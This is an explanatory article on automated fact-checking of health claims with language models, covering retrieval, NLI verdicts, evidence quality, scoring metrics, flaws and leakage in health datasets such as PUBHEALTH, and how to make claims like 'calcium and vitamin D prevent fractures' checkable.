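# Automated fact-checking of health claims with language models: evidence, explanations and the limits of retrieval

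## What automated fact-checking of health claims involves

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports a statement. A health fact-checking system takes a claim, a statement about health that can be checked against evidence, and searches for relevant medical evidence. It then returns a verdict: supported, refuted, mixed or not enough evidence. Many systems also write an explanation that justifies the verdict to the reader. Fact-checking comes from journalism. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) write in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that a professional can need several hours or even days to check a single claim.

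### One claim from start to finish

Automated fact-checking starts with finding the claim to check. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) gathered claims from news and fact-checking websites, including "Expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic." If this claim appeared in a social media post about clearing out a cupboard, a system would need to separate it from the story around it. The story is uncheckable because nobody can collect evidence on what one person did in their kitchen. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as another example of an uncheckable statement. Many systems also rank claims by check-worthiness, which is roughly whether the public would want to know if they are true. This judgment is subjective and changes with the news.

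The system next retrieves evidence from a collection chosen as trustworthy, such as journal abstracts or the pages of health agencies. Older search methods match words and give rare words more weight. Newer ones turn the claim and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers that represent meaning) and pick the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's. Kotonya and Toni did this on a small scale by ranking the sentences of an article about the claim and keeping the closest five. For the pancake claim, a good search returns passages on mould and expiry dates rather than pancake recipes, which resemble the claim but don't help to check it.

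The system then gives a verdict. The journalists who checked this claim rated it a "mixture", because mix that contains mould can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but mix that is only past its date is not inherently dangerous to ordinarily healthy people. A system that found only the passage on mould might well return "supported", and one that found only the passage on dates would return "refuted". If it found neither, the right verdict would be "not enough evidence", which leaves open whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems accept their evidence without checking it. The verdict therefore shows whether the claim agrees with the collection the system searched.

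The last stage is the explanation. For the pancake claim, the journalists wrote two short parts, one on what is true and one on what is false. Guo and colleagues consider a list of the retrieved passages a weak substitute, because it doesn't show the reader how the system got from the passages to the verdict. They also distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, from a faithful one, which reflects what the verdict was based on. A paragraph about mould allergy would be plausible here, but it would be unfaithful if the software had based its verdict only on the word "toxic".

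### Where the language model comes in

Fact-checking systems use language models in two ways. The first is as a classifier, which reads the claim and the evidence and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For the pancake claim, the output might be 0.15 for supported, 0.25 for refuted, 0.50 for mixed and 0.10 for not enough evidence. The best-known classifiers are based on BERT, which Google released in 2018. A classifier cannot write sentences, so Kotonya and Toni had to train a second model to produce the explanations.

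A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, can handle every stage. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, describes workflows in which one model picks out the claim, retrieves evidence, judges whether the evidence supports the claim and reports how certain the judgement is. *Tell Me Why* (2024), an early test of such models on health, evaluated how well open and closed models judge public health claims and explain their judgements.

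The convenience of generative models comes with a risk that they will invent evidence, whereas a classifier can misread evidence but not make it up. Studies that Nan reviews document made-up references and clinical details in fluent, confident prose. The speed of generation is also a concern. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that produced 102 misleading blog posts, with fabricated references, in 65 minutes.

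A language model can check a claim from memory, using only what it learned in training, or it can use documents. Researchers tried the first approach in 2020 with BERT as the only source of evidence. Guo and colleagues object that this approach is likely to pass on biases from training and provides nothing on which to base a justification. The model's memory also excludes anything later than its training data.

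Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search before the model answers. In a typical set-up, software splits a collection of documents into passages and stores a vector for each one. It then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the claim and puts them in the model's prompt, along with the claim and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. Readers can check the cited passages, and editors can replace an old document without retraining the model. The model can still misread a passage or add information from its training that the passages don't contain. Nan lists RAG among the measures that reduce fabricated content, but notes that it can fail when the sources are incomplete or out of date.

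### Comparing a claim with a passage

Many verdicts rely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In fact-checking, the first text is the passage and the second is the claim. An NLI model returns three probabilities that add up to 1. Given a passage stating that out-of-date pancake mix does not harm healthy people, it might return 0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.06 for neutral, which counts towards a verdict of "refuted". A recipe might score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, so the system can ignore it. When there are several passages, the simplest method is to join them into one text and run the comparison once. More complex systems use a separate component to combine the evidence.

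Entailment is stricter than what people usually mean by support. Kotonya and Toni tested whether every sentence of an explanation entailed its claim. In a sample of 25 claims, human annotators judged that 76.8% of the journalists' explanations met this criterion. When the same criterion was applied to the full test set with three NLI models, none passed more than 9% of the explanations. That gap matters in medicine, where a study can strongly support a claim without strictly implying it.

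NLI also does not account for the quality of the evidence. It treats a sentence from an experiment on mice the same way as a sentence from a trial with thousands of patients.

### Why some medical evidence counts for more

Laboratory studies gave a reason to believe the claim that beta-carotene supplements protect against lung cancer, because beta-carotene can act as an antioxidant in a test tube. But these studies, which work with chemicals, cells or animals, could not show what a daily pill does to a person.

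Observational studies come closer to showing whether a health claim is true. Researchers record how people live and what happens to them, without assigning anyone a treatment. Several such studies found less lung cancer among people who ate more food rich in beta-carotene. But people who eat a lot of vegetables differ from other people in many ways, including how much they smoke, and any of those differences could explain the lower cancer rate.

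A randomised controlled trial removes most of that doubt by assigning people to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. In 1994 researchers in Finland reported a trial of about 29,000 male smokers. Those who took beta-carotene developed 18% more lung cancer than those who did not, so the promising observational result was misleading, at least for smokers.

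One trial can still mislead by chance or through bad design. A systematic review finds, grades and combines all the trials on a question by a stated method, which makes it harder to pick a trial just because it supports a preferred conclusion. A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations that a medical body issues on a given date, after weighing the research together with harms, costs and alternatives. For instance, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended in 2022 against taking beta-carotene to prevent cancer or heart disease.

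The usual ranking runs upwards in that order, from laboratory studies to systematic reviews. In practice, guidelines are often placed at the top, although they are judgements based on the other kinds of evidence and add no new data. The ranking is a rule of thumb, since a large, careful observational study can deserve more trust than a small, sloppy trial, and a review of poor trials is still poor evidence. Some questions will never have a trial. Nobody could assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the case against cigarettes rests largely on observational research. The ranking still matters, because a system that retrieved only the early observational papers on beta-carotene would return "supported" and could cite real, correctly quoted studies for that verdict.

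### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when some labels are rare. If the correct label is "supported" for 90 of 100 claims and "refuted" for the other 10, a system that always answers "supported" is 90% accurate but catches none of the false claims.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that got it. F1 combines the two:

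F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, "supported" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. "Refuted" has an F1 of 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.47, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The choice of score changes how large an improvement looks. When Kotonya and Toni replaced ordinary BERT with SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.7%, while macro-F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

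Both scores assume that somebody knows the right verdict, and people disagree. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kotonya and Toni's five annotators agreed 62% of the time on two-option questions about the journalists' explanations. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.50, or 0.24, which is low. On four-option questions they agreed only 54.4% of the time, but kappa is higher, at 0.39, because guessing would give 25%. A common variant, Cohen's kappa, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Sun and colleagues had a human reviewer and GPT-4o screen papers for their review and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, which they call substantial agreement.

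### From political claims to health

Automated fact-checking began with political claims. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating fact-checking as a sequence of language-processing tasks, and they assembled 106 statements from the American site PolitiFact. The Liar dataset followed in 2017 with 12,836 statements rated on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Some early systems used no evidence and judged a claim by its wording and by details such as who had said it. FEVER, introduced in 2018, required systems to return the sentences that settled each claim as well as the verdict. Its 185,445 claims were made by altering sentences from Wikipedia.

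Kotonya and Toni (2020) were the first to study explainable fact-checking for claims that take specialist knowledge to check. They introduced PUBHEALTH, a data set of 11,832 health claims with explanations by journalists. Fact-checking systems have since begun to produce longer text. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for the newest task, writing a complete fact-checking article that a professional could publish.

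Researchers most often have professional fact-checkers in mind as the users of automated fact-checking. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide, up from about 180 at the end of 2016. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% of organisations reported falling revenue. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that fact-checking organisations are increasingly adopting generative AI for verification, but many fact-checkers have had doubts about automation. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and found that they needed explanations that trace the model's reasoning, point to specific evidence and show any gaps. An earlier evaluation cited in that paper gives the doubts some support, since journalists found that one tool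 had classified only 59% of claims accurately.

Content moderators on social media platforms can use a simpler method, which is to match new posts to claims that someone has already checked. Misleading claims recur, and spotting a repeat is easier than checking a claim from scratch, though Guo and colleagues warn that an old fact-check can go out of date.

The public is by far the largest group of users. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a treatment works gets a verdict and an explanation, usually without a journalist being involved, though few of these people would call it fact-checking.

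Fact-checking methods built for politics do not fully work for health claims. To check Donald Trump's 2020 statement that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs, PolitiFact mainly had to count jobs over a chosen period, and the figure before the pandemic was about 450,000. A careful reader can follow that check, but health claims often take expertise even to understand. Kotonya and Toni compared their health claims with the claims in four other collections and found theirs the hardest to read, at college level on one of the two scales they used. Health evidence also varies in strength, as with beta-carotene, so finding a real study that agrees with a claim does little to show that the claim is true.

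The right answer can also depend on the person and the date. Old pancake mix that has grown mould is more dangerous for someone with a mould allergy. Clinicians make such questions precise by stating the population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO), which people posting online rarely do. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. In a randomised trial reported in 2015, eating peanut early greatly reduced peanut allergy, and by 2017 US guidelines recommended introducing it at four to six months to many infants in the same risk group. A system that relied today on a genuine 2001 leaflet with the older advice would return the wrong verdict, even though the leaflet came from a reputable medical body.

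## Choosing verdict labels and test claims

Builders of health fact-checking systems have to decide which verdicts a system can give and which claims to test it on before they choose a model. Most take both from a public data set, and the choice of data set can change a score more than the choice of model. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained a small language model to sort claims into three labels. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 on the data set it was trained on and 0.44 on another data set with the same three labels.

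### What the labels have to separate

The difference between "true" and "supported" matters most when documents are missing. One of Kumar's test claims is "Statins increase blood cholesterol", with no evidence attached. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned "refuted", which is medically correct, since doctors prescribe statins to lower cholesterol. This is scored as an error because the correct label in the data set is "not enough evidence". A builder has to decide whether the system should judge the truth of a claim or only how well the documents support it, and state that choice in the system's instructions.

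"Not enough evidence" covers situations that a reader would want to tell apart, such as a herb that nobody has tested and one that six trials have tested with conflicting results. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five clinical experts to check claims from Reddit against abstracts of randomised trials, and gave them separate labels for "no relevant abstracts" and "inconclusive". Other researchers merge such labels to make data sets compatible. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a benchmark that turns research questions into claims and converts the answer "maybe" into "not enough information". It also merges "neutral" and "not relevant" into that label. A system can therefore do well on this benchmark without distinguishing an unclear result from an irrelevant document.

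Finer verdict labels reduce agreement between annotators. The experts in Joseph and colleagues' study chose among six labels, and in the final round their kappa was only 0.12, although they had all read the same abstracts. Partial support is especially hard to judge. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a claim that meditation, yoga and deep breathing can all help to manage stress with evidence that covers only meditation. Its table gives "partially supported" as the correct label, but its text calls "supported" the appropriate one. The discrepancy may be a slip, but the two labels are easy to confuse.

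Four labels (supported, refuted, mixed and not enough evidence) are a workable compromise for most systems. Storing a short reason with every "not enough evidence" verdict helps the builder later distinguish an untested herb from one whose effects are disputed.

### How Kotonya and Toni built PUBHEALTH

PUBHEALTH, the 2020 data set that contains the pancake-mix claim, shows how much a set of labels depends on early decisions. Kotonya and Toni scraped 39,301 items: 27,578 fact-checks from five sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact; 9,023 health headlines from the news agencies Associated Press (AP) and Reuters; and 2,700 reviews from Health News Review, a site that graded health journalism.

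Most of the fact-checks concerned politics or economics, so Kotonya and Toni filtered them with a lexicon of 7,000 health terms gathered from health information websites and 65 of their own. They kept an item if its claim or its article contained more than three different terms. This test is loose because "death", "hospital", "nurse" and "bleeding" are all on the list, and a report of a shooting could contain all four. They also removed claims shorter than 25 characters or longer than 400, very short explanations, and anything that ended in a question mark. That left 11,832 claims.

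Kotonya and Toni reduced the 141 different ratings used in the fact-checks and reviews to four labels. They dropped claims whose rating fitted none of the four.

| Label | Some of the original ratings | Claims | From AP and Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | mostly true; 4 or 5 stars; "truth but an opinion!" | 6,176 | 4,103 |
| False | barely true; 0, 1 or 2 stars; misattributed | 3,570 | 0 |
| Mixture | half true; 3 stars; outdated; lacks context | 1,738 | 0 |
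| Unproven | no evidence; unsupported; investigation pending | 348 | 0 |

The counts used here for mixture and unproven, 1,738 and 348, are the sums of the paper's rows for each website. The paper prints totals of 1,526 and 299, but only the sums bring the four labels to 11,832 claims. The paper also describes false claims as the majority, although 52% of the claims are true.

The verdict model judged each claim from the five closest sentences in its article, and its accuracy depended heavily on that selection. Ordinary BERT reached 66.0% accuracy with the closest five sentences, 55.4% with the whole article and 21.0% with five random sentences. SciBERT did best, with 69.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.705. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the faults in PUBHEALTH's labels still matter because researchers still train and test systems on it.

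### What the PUBHEALTH labels measure

Some PUBHEALTH labels reflect how well a news story was reported rather than whether its claim was true. Health News Review supplied 2,403 claims, a fifth of the data set, and rated stories on criteria such as whether they covered costs and harms. A poor story about a true finding could therefore be labelled "false". PUBHEALTH labels the claim "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy" as "mixture", although the US Food and Drug Administration did allow it in December 2015.

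Ratings were also merged inconsistently. "Truth! but now resolved!" was mapped to true, while "truth! but resolved!" was mapped to mixture. "Outdated" was also mapped to mixture, so a system trained on these labels cannot learn to distinguish outdated claims from claims that were always only partly true.

The largest problem is the news headlines. Kotonya and Toni removed a few types of AP and Reuters headlines, such as corrections and interviews, and assumed that the rest were true. These headlines make up two thirds of the true claims, and every claim from either agency is labelled true. A model can therefore do well by recognising the style of an agency headline, such as "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", without learning anything about its subject.

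The paper's counts give a rough estimate of how accurate a model could be using only the website's name. A rule that always returned each site's most common label would be right for 7,699 of the 11,832 claims, or 65.1%, not far below SciBERT's 69.7% on the test claims. However, its macro-F1 would be only 0.36 because it would never return "mixture" or "unproven", so SciBERT must have learned more than where the claims came from.

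The model may have learned partly from verdicts stated in the evidence. The five evidence sentences come from the article that judges the claim, so they can include a line such as "What's false: ...", but a new claim has no such article yet.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, define leaked evidence as information that existed only after somebody had checked the claim. They argue that realistic evidence must be unleaked and sufficient to justify the verdict. None of the ten data sets of real-world misinformation that they surveyed met both conditions. They rate PUBHEALTH's evidence as unleaked but insufficient. That rating applies to the documents that the fact-checkers cited, which Kotonya and Toni also collected but the verdict model did not read, so it does not contradict the point about PUBHEALTH's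 article sentences.

Glockner and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on MultiFC, a general data set of fact-checked claims with Google results as evidence. They found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims. On claims from PolitiFact, a BERT model was right 59.3% of the time when the evidence contained a detected leak and 25.9% of the time when it did not. Hiding the claim from the model only lowered its accuracy on leaked evidence to 59.2%, so it was mostly relying on other people's verdicts.

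### Where other data sets get their claims and verdicts

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset built without journalists. Experts wrote about 1,400 claims based on biomedical papers, and annotators marked the sentences in research abstracts that supported or refuted each one. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) explains that the false claims are artificial because they negate true ones. According to *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), COVID-Fact started with 1,296 claims from a Reddit forum about COVID-19 and used software to produce the refuted claims by changing key words. Unlike many real rumours, an artificial false claim always has a document that contradicts it.

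HealthVer uses false claims that people had published. Sarrouti and colleagues (2021) took 1,855 claims from search results for health questions about COVID-19 and compared them with scientific articles. In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, they found that training on these real claims worked much better than training on synthetic or general ones. HealthVer's labels apply to 14,330 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence, so the same claim can be supported in one pair and refuted in another. A high score on HealthVer therefore shows that a model can compare two texts, but not that it can combine several texts into a verdict.

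Kumar's results show that a model trained carelessly on SciFact can fail on other data. Researchers commonly give the model only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no marked sentences, so they are the only claims with an empty evidence field. Every model that Kumar trained on SciFact scored a perfect F1 of 1 on that label, apparently by relying on the empty field. On HealthVer, where the field always contains text, one of these models scored 0.003 on the same label. Models trained on an equally small sample of HealthVer transferred much better to SciFact, where the best reached a macro-F1 of 0.69. A builder can remove this particular shortcut by supplying whole abstracts.

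*HealthFC* (2024) has the best-supported verdicts of the group. Medical experts labelled its 750 claims using clinical trials and systematic reviews. The claims concern everyday questions, such as whether the herb cat's claw helps with joint disease. However, the dataset's small size makes it hard to distinguish between two systems of similar quality.

MEDFACT (2025) is far larger, and its claims come from a chatbot. Chen and colleagues took Chinese patients' questions, had one language model answer them and had another break the answers into 7,409 claims. A Google search supplied three pages for each claim, and a third model condensed the pages into evidence and proposed a label. Two undergraduates with medical backgrounds then revised the labels. When a third annotator reviewed samples of their work, agreement (kappa) was 0.82. That figure probably overstates how reliable the labels are,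 because people who start from a suggested answer tend to agree with it.

| Data set | Claims | Source of the claims | Who decided the verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 | Fact-checks, news headlines and news reviews | Journalists and reviewers; agency headlines assumed true | The article about the claim |
| SciFact | 1,409 | Experts, working from papers | Expert annotators | Research abstracts |
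| HealthVer | 1,855 | Search results about COVID-19 | Annotators, one pair at a time | Scientific articles |
| COVID-Fact | 4,086 | Reddit, plus altered copies | Mostly the method of construction | Google results |
| HealthFC | 750 | A health fact-checking site | Medical experts | Trials and systematic reviews |
| MEDFACT | 7,409 | Chatbot answers | A language model, then students | Web pages condensed by a model |

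The total for COVID-Fact comes from *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026).

HealthFC is the best first test for a system that answers the public's questions about treatments, and HealthVer is a larger second test. MEDFACT suits a system that checks chatbot answers, but its verdicts are less authoritative than HealthFC's because they come from students rather than experts.

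### Combined data sets and leakage

Because the good data sets are small, researchers often combine several. This can tie the label to the source, as in PUBHEALTH. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combined 448 claims from SciFact with 1,587 from CliniFact, a collection of claims from clinical research. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact, and all the claims labelled as having not enough evidence came from CliniFact. The researchers acknowledge that some differences between systems may be due to differences between the two collections.

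Joining data sets also makes leakage between training and test claims harder to spot. Suppose one abstract reports no benefit from a drug, and a data set pairs it with three claims that the drug works. If a random split puts two of the pairs in the training set and the third in the test set, a model can learn that this abstract goes with "refuted" and label the third claim correctly without comparing it with the abstract.

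Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, looked for such overlaps in CARE-XAI, which combines PUBHEALTH, SciFact, HealthVer, HealthFC and PubMedQA (a set of research questions). Of the 1,752 rows in the test set, only 9 exactly repeated a claim from another part of the data. But 588 rows, a third of the test set, shared their exact evidence text with another part, so checking the claims alone would have missed most of the overlap. A search for close matches also found 360 near-duplicate pairs, which exact matching can miss.

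Deka and Singh then removed 591 rows with a stricter filter and scored their systems again. Average macro-F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.529 for their classifiers, and from 0.394 to 0.356 for language models they had not trained on CARE-XAI. Memorising the training set cannot explain the language models' drop, because they never saw it. The removed rows were probably easier, so the change in score is a poor measure of how much leakage helped. These systems also did not read the reference evidence during the test, and a system that does could gain more from the overlap.

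### How accuracy hides a rare label

Consider a test of 200 claims: 120 supported, 60 with not enough evidence and 20 refuted. Two invented systems give these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims labelled correctly | 114 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Not-enough-evidence claims labelled correctly | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Refuted claims labelled correctly | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
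| Refuted claims labelled "supported" | 12 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 83% |

System A has the higher accuracy but misses 18 of the 20 false claims. If A never gives the label "refuted" wrongly, its precision on that label is 2/2 and its recall is 2/20, for an F1 of 0.18. If B gives the label wrongly nine times, its precision is 16/25 and its recall is 16/20, for an F1 of 0.71. If the rest of A's mistakes are spread evenly enough to give F1 scores of about 0.90 and 0.86 on the other two labels, its macro-F1 is 0.65. If B scores 0.88 and 0.79 on those labels, its macro-F1 is 0.79.

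Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was slightly more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen3 8B (81.1% against 80.8%). But Llama identified only 39% of the contradicted claims, while Qwen identified 80%. Llama also labelled 32 contradicted claims "support", compared with two for Qwen. For a health service, Qwen would be the safer choice.

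Only 0.97% of the claims in MEDFACT are refuted. GPT-4o mini reached 71.0% accuracy on the test claims, while a system that always answered "supported" would reach 64.0%. Its macro-F1 was 0.43, compared with 0.77 for people. Macro-F1 is still affected by small numbers, because the test set contains about 15 refuted claims and a single one changes recall on that label by nearly seven percentage points.

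### Checks to run before trusting a score

1. Compare the file with the paper. The copy of PUBHEALTH on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets, has 12,292 rows where the paper has 11,832 claims. The loading script on Hugging Face also replaces missing labels with −1, and those rows need to come out before scoring.

2. Score some systems that ought to fail. One should always return the commonest label, another should see only the source, and a third should see only the claim. On CARE-XAI, Deka and Singh's classifiers averaged a macro-F1 of 0.547 from the claim alone and 0.692 with the reference evidence, so much of the score did not depend on evidence. If a full system barely beats the claim-only one, the test says little about its ability to check facts.

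3. Split by document. All the claims that share an article or abstract should go into the same part of the data, and a search for near-duplicates should follow the search for exact ones.

4. Remove evidence that already judges the claim. This includes fact-checks of the same claim by other organisations and posts that repeat their findings.

5. Report every label and every source separately, with the number of claims behind each figure. System B's 16 out of 20 looks like 80% recall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

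6. Test on a second data set that somebody else built from different sources, without further training. A large fall, like the one Kumar found, suggests that the model learned the habits of the first data set.

7. Include recent claims. A language model may have read the published fact-check of an older claim during training, and no split of the data can remove that.

8. Ask a clinician to label a sample without seeing the official verdicts. Where the clinician and the data set often disagree, a higher score may only mean that the system has learned the data set's mistakes.

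## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

The claim "Calcium and vitamin D prevent fractures" leaves out who takes the supplements, how much they take and what counts as preventing a fracture. Trials support some versions of the claim and refute others. It is therefore underspecified, meaning that it omits something its truth depends on. A system that checks it as written ends up choosing one version, usually without telling the reader which.

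### From a post to a checkable claim

Suppose someone posts this on a forum: "Mum is 84 and moved into a care home last month. Calcium and vitamin D prevent fractures and they're completely safe, so I'm ordering some."

The first step is to split the post into statements that could each be true or false on their own. A language model can do this if the prompt asks for such a list. This post contains at least two statements, one about fractures and one about safety, and they need different evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) reviewed both questions for its draft recommendation, *Vitamin D, Calcium, or Combined Supplementation for the Primary Prevention of Falls* (2024). It found that about 2 more people in every 1,000 developed kidney stones when they took vitamin D, with or without calcium. This refutes "completely safe" whatever the verdict on fractures, but a single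 verdict of "mixed" for the whole post would hide that.

Splitting a claim at every "and" can lose the claim the person made. "Calcium prevents fractures" and "vitamin D prevents fractures" leave out the combination, which is what this poster plans to buy. *Calcium, vitamin D, or combined supplementation to prevent fractures and falls* (Masse, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) pooled 69 randomised trials with 153,902 participants and analysed calcium, vitamin D and the combination separately. A risk ratio divides the risk in the supplement group by the risk in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. The risk ratio for any fracture was 1.00 for vitamin D alone, 0.91 for calcium alone (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.01) and 0.91 for the combination (0.84 to 0.99). A system that checked only the single supplements would miss the combination, the only one of the three with a statistically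 clear effect.

The next step is to rewrite the extracted claim with enough context to make sense by itself, which researchers call decontextualisation. When software extracts "calcium and vitamin D prevent fractures" from the post, it leaves out the mother's age and the care home. Missing details may be elsewhere in the post, in earlier messages or in the name of the forum.

PICO then gives the system a form to fill in:

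| Part | What the post gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A woman of 84 in a care home | Her vitamin D level; whether she takes osteoporosis drugs |
| Intervention | Calcium with vitamin D | The dose, and for how long |
| Comparator | Nothing, though "no supplements" is a fair guess | Whether she already takes any |
| Outcome | Fractures | Which bones, and how large a reduction |

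People seldom mention a comparator, so it is easy to forget. Joseph and colleagues, whose experts checked claims from Reddit, left it out of their form for that reason. One of their claims came from a person with lupus whose doctor had recommended prednisone, a steroid, to reduce inflammation in the kidneys. One expert decided that the trials supported the claim, and another that they partly refuted it. A third found none of the trials relevant because all the groups in them had taken prednisone, so none showed what happens without it. Joseph and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of populations, treatments and outcomes in the post, but stating the comparator would have made the third expert's problem obvious at once.

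The last details needed to check a claim are dose, place and time. Place can mean a setting, such as a care home, or a country, which matters because vaccination schedules differ between countries. Time covers how long the treatment lasts and the date of the question, which matters because guidance changes. The system should mark each detail as stated, inferred or missing, and keep the original wording beside the rewritten claim, because a model that fills in a missing dose with a plausible one changes the claim.

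For the mother, a checkable version would be "In women in their eighties who live in care homes, taking 800 international units (IU) of vitamin D and 1,200 mg of calcium a day for 18 months reduces hip fractures, compared with taking neither." The dose and duration come from a trial rather than the post, so the system has to show the poster that it added them.

### How the details change the verdict

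Most of the people in Masse and colleagues' trials lived at home and were not at high risk of fractures. Their median age was 71, according to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors. Masse and colleagues concluded that the supplements had little to no benefit. The USPSTF's draft recommends against vitamin D, with or without calcium, for preventing a first fracture in postmenopausal women and in men aged 60 or over. The draft doesn't apply to people in nursing homes or to anyone with diagnosed osteoporosis or vitamin D deficiency.

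The best evidence in favour comes from Decalyos I, a nursing-home trial. According to *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures*, a review for clinicians, the women had a mean age of 84 and took the doses in the rewritten claim. Hip fractures fell by 43% over 18 months. The trial may fit the mother less well than it appears to, because *Calcium Supplementation* reports that these women were severely deficient in vitamin D, with an average level of 14 nmol/L in the placebo group. Reid and Bolland (2020), in *Calcium and/or Vitamin D Supplementation for the Prevention of Fragility Fractures*, report that vitamin D improved bone density only in people who started below 30 nmol/L, and that deficiency usually results from too little sunlight.

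Living in a care home may therefore be partly a proxy for vitamin D deficiency. The poster's mother moved in only last month, so she may not resemble the women in the trial, and her blood test matters more than where she lives. If she is severely deficient, the claim has reasonable support. If her level is normal, Decalyos I is weak evidence for her, and the safer verdict is "not enough evidence".

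Dose seems to matter less than a comparison of the Women's Health Initiative with Decalyos I would suggest. The Women's Health Initiative gave women 400 IU of vitamin D and 1,000 mg of calcium and found no significant reduction in hip fractures. Its doses were lower than those in Decalyos I, but its participants were also younger, lived at home and were not severely deficient, so we can't attribute the difference in results to dose alone. When the USPSTF compared trials above and below 400 IU, it found no significant difference in fractures. Its earlier recommendation, from 2018, did depend on dose. According to a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the USPSTF advised postmenopausal women against low doses and found too little evidence to judge higher ones. It also found too little evidence for men and premenopausal women.

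A checkable claim also has to say how large a reduction in fractures counts as "preventing" them. A risk ratio of 0.91 means 9% fewer people with a fracture, which Masse and colleagues considered too small to matter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to meta-analysis looking at evidence for vitamin D supplementation*, the bioengineer Donal McNally questions their threshold for an important reduction. For hip fractures, the threshold was 0.7 percentage points, and the risk without supplements was between 1.3% and 1.8%, so a treatment would have to prevent roughly 40% to 54% of hip fractures to meet it.

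| Version of the claim | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combined supplements slightly lower fracture risk in adults who mostly live at home | Supported | Masse and colleagues |
| They lower it by enough to matter | Refuted, if one accepts the threshold | Masse and colleagues |
| Vitamin D alone lowers it | Refuted | Masse and colleagues |
| Combined supplements reduce hip fractures in severely deficient nursing-home residents in their eighties | Supported, largely by one trial | *Calcium Supplementation* |
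| Supplements prevent fractures in women before menopause | Not enough evidence | The USPSTF's 2018 recommendation |

The claim needs a separate version for people who take osteoporosis drugs, because Masse and colleagues excluded them. Cassella (2026), in *Common Bone Health Supplements Do Little to Prevent Fractures, Major Review Finds*, adds that very few of the trials involved people with severe deficiency. Her headline mentions neither limit, so a system that retrieved only the headline would return "refuted" for almost everybody.

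### What happened when experts checked Reddit claims

To find out how well a system could do at best, Joseph and colleagues gave the difficult parts to people. They took their claims from RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 Reddit posts about 24 health conditions. A language model extracted the population, intervention and outcome from each post, and a search supplied ten abstracts from a database of about 800,000 randomised trials. Five experts then read the whole post, rated each abstract for relevance and chose an overall verdict. They also wrote a short explanation and could add a second verdict based on their own expertise. Each claim took about 20 minutes.

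The experts checked ten claims in the first round and five in the second. Agreement was low, so Joseph and colleagues clarified the instructions, improved the search and tried to remove claims that no trial could test. In the final round, which used five new claims, the experts still chose "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of their 25 judgements. All five chose it for three of the claims.

The low kappa for the overall verdict in that round (0.124) makes the experts look more divided than they were. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is at least 64% when four fifths of all judgements carry the same label. A kappa of 0.124 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 70%, and the experts mostly agreed that the abstracts were no use.

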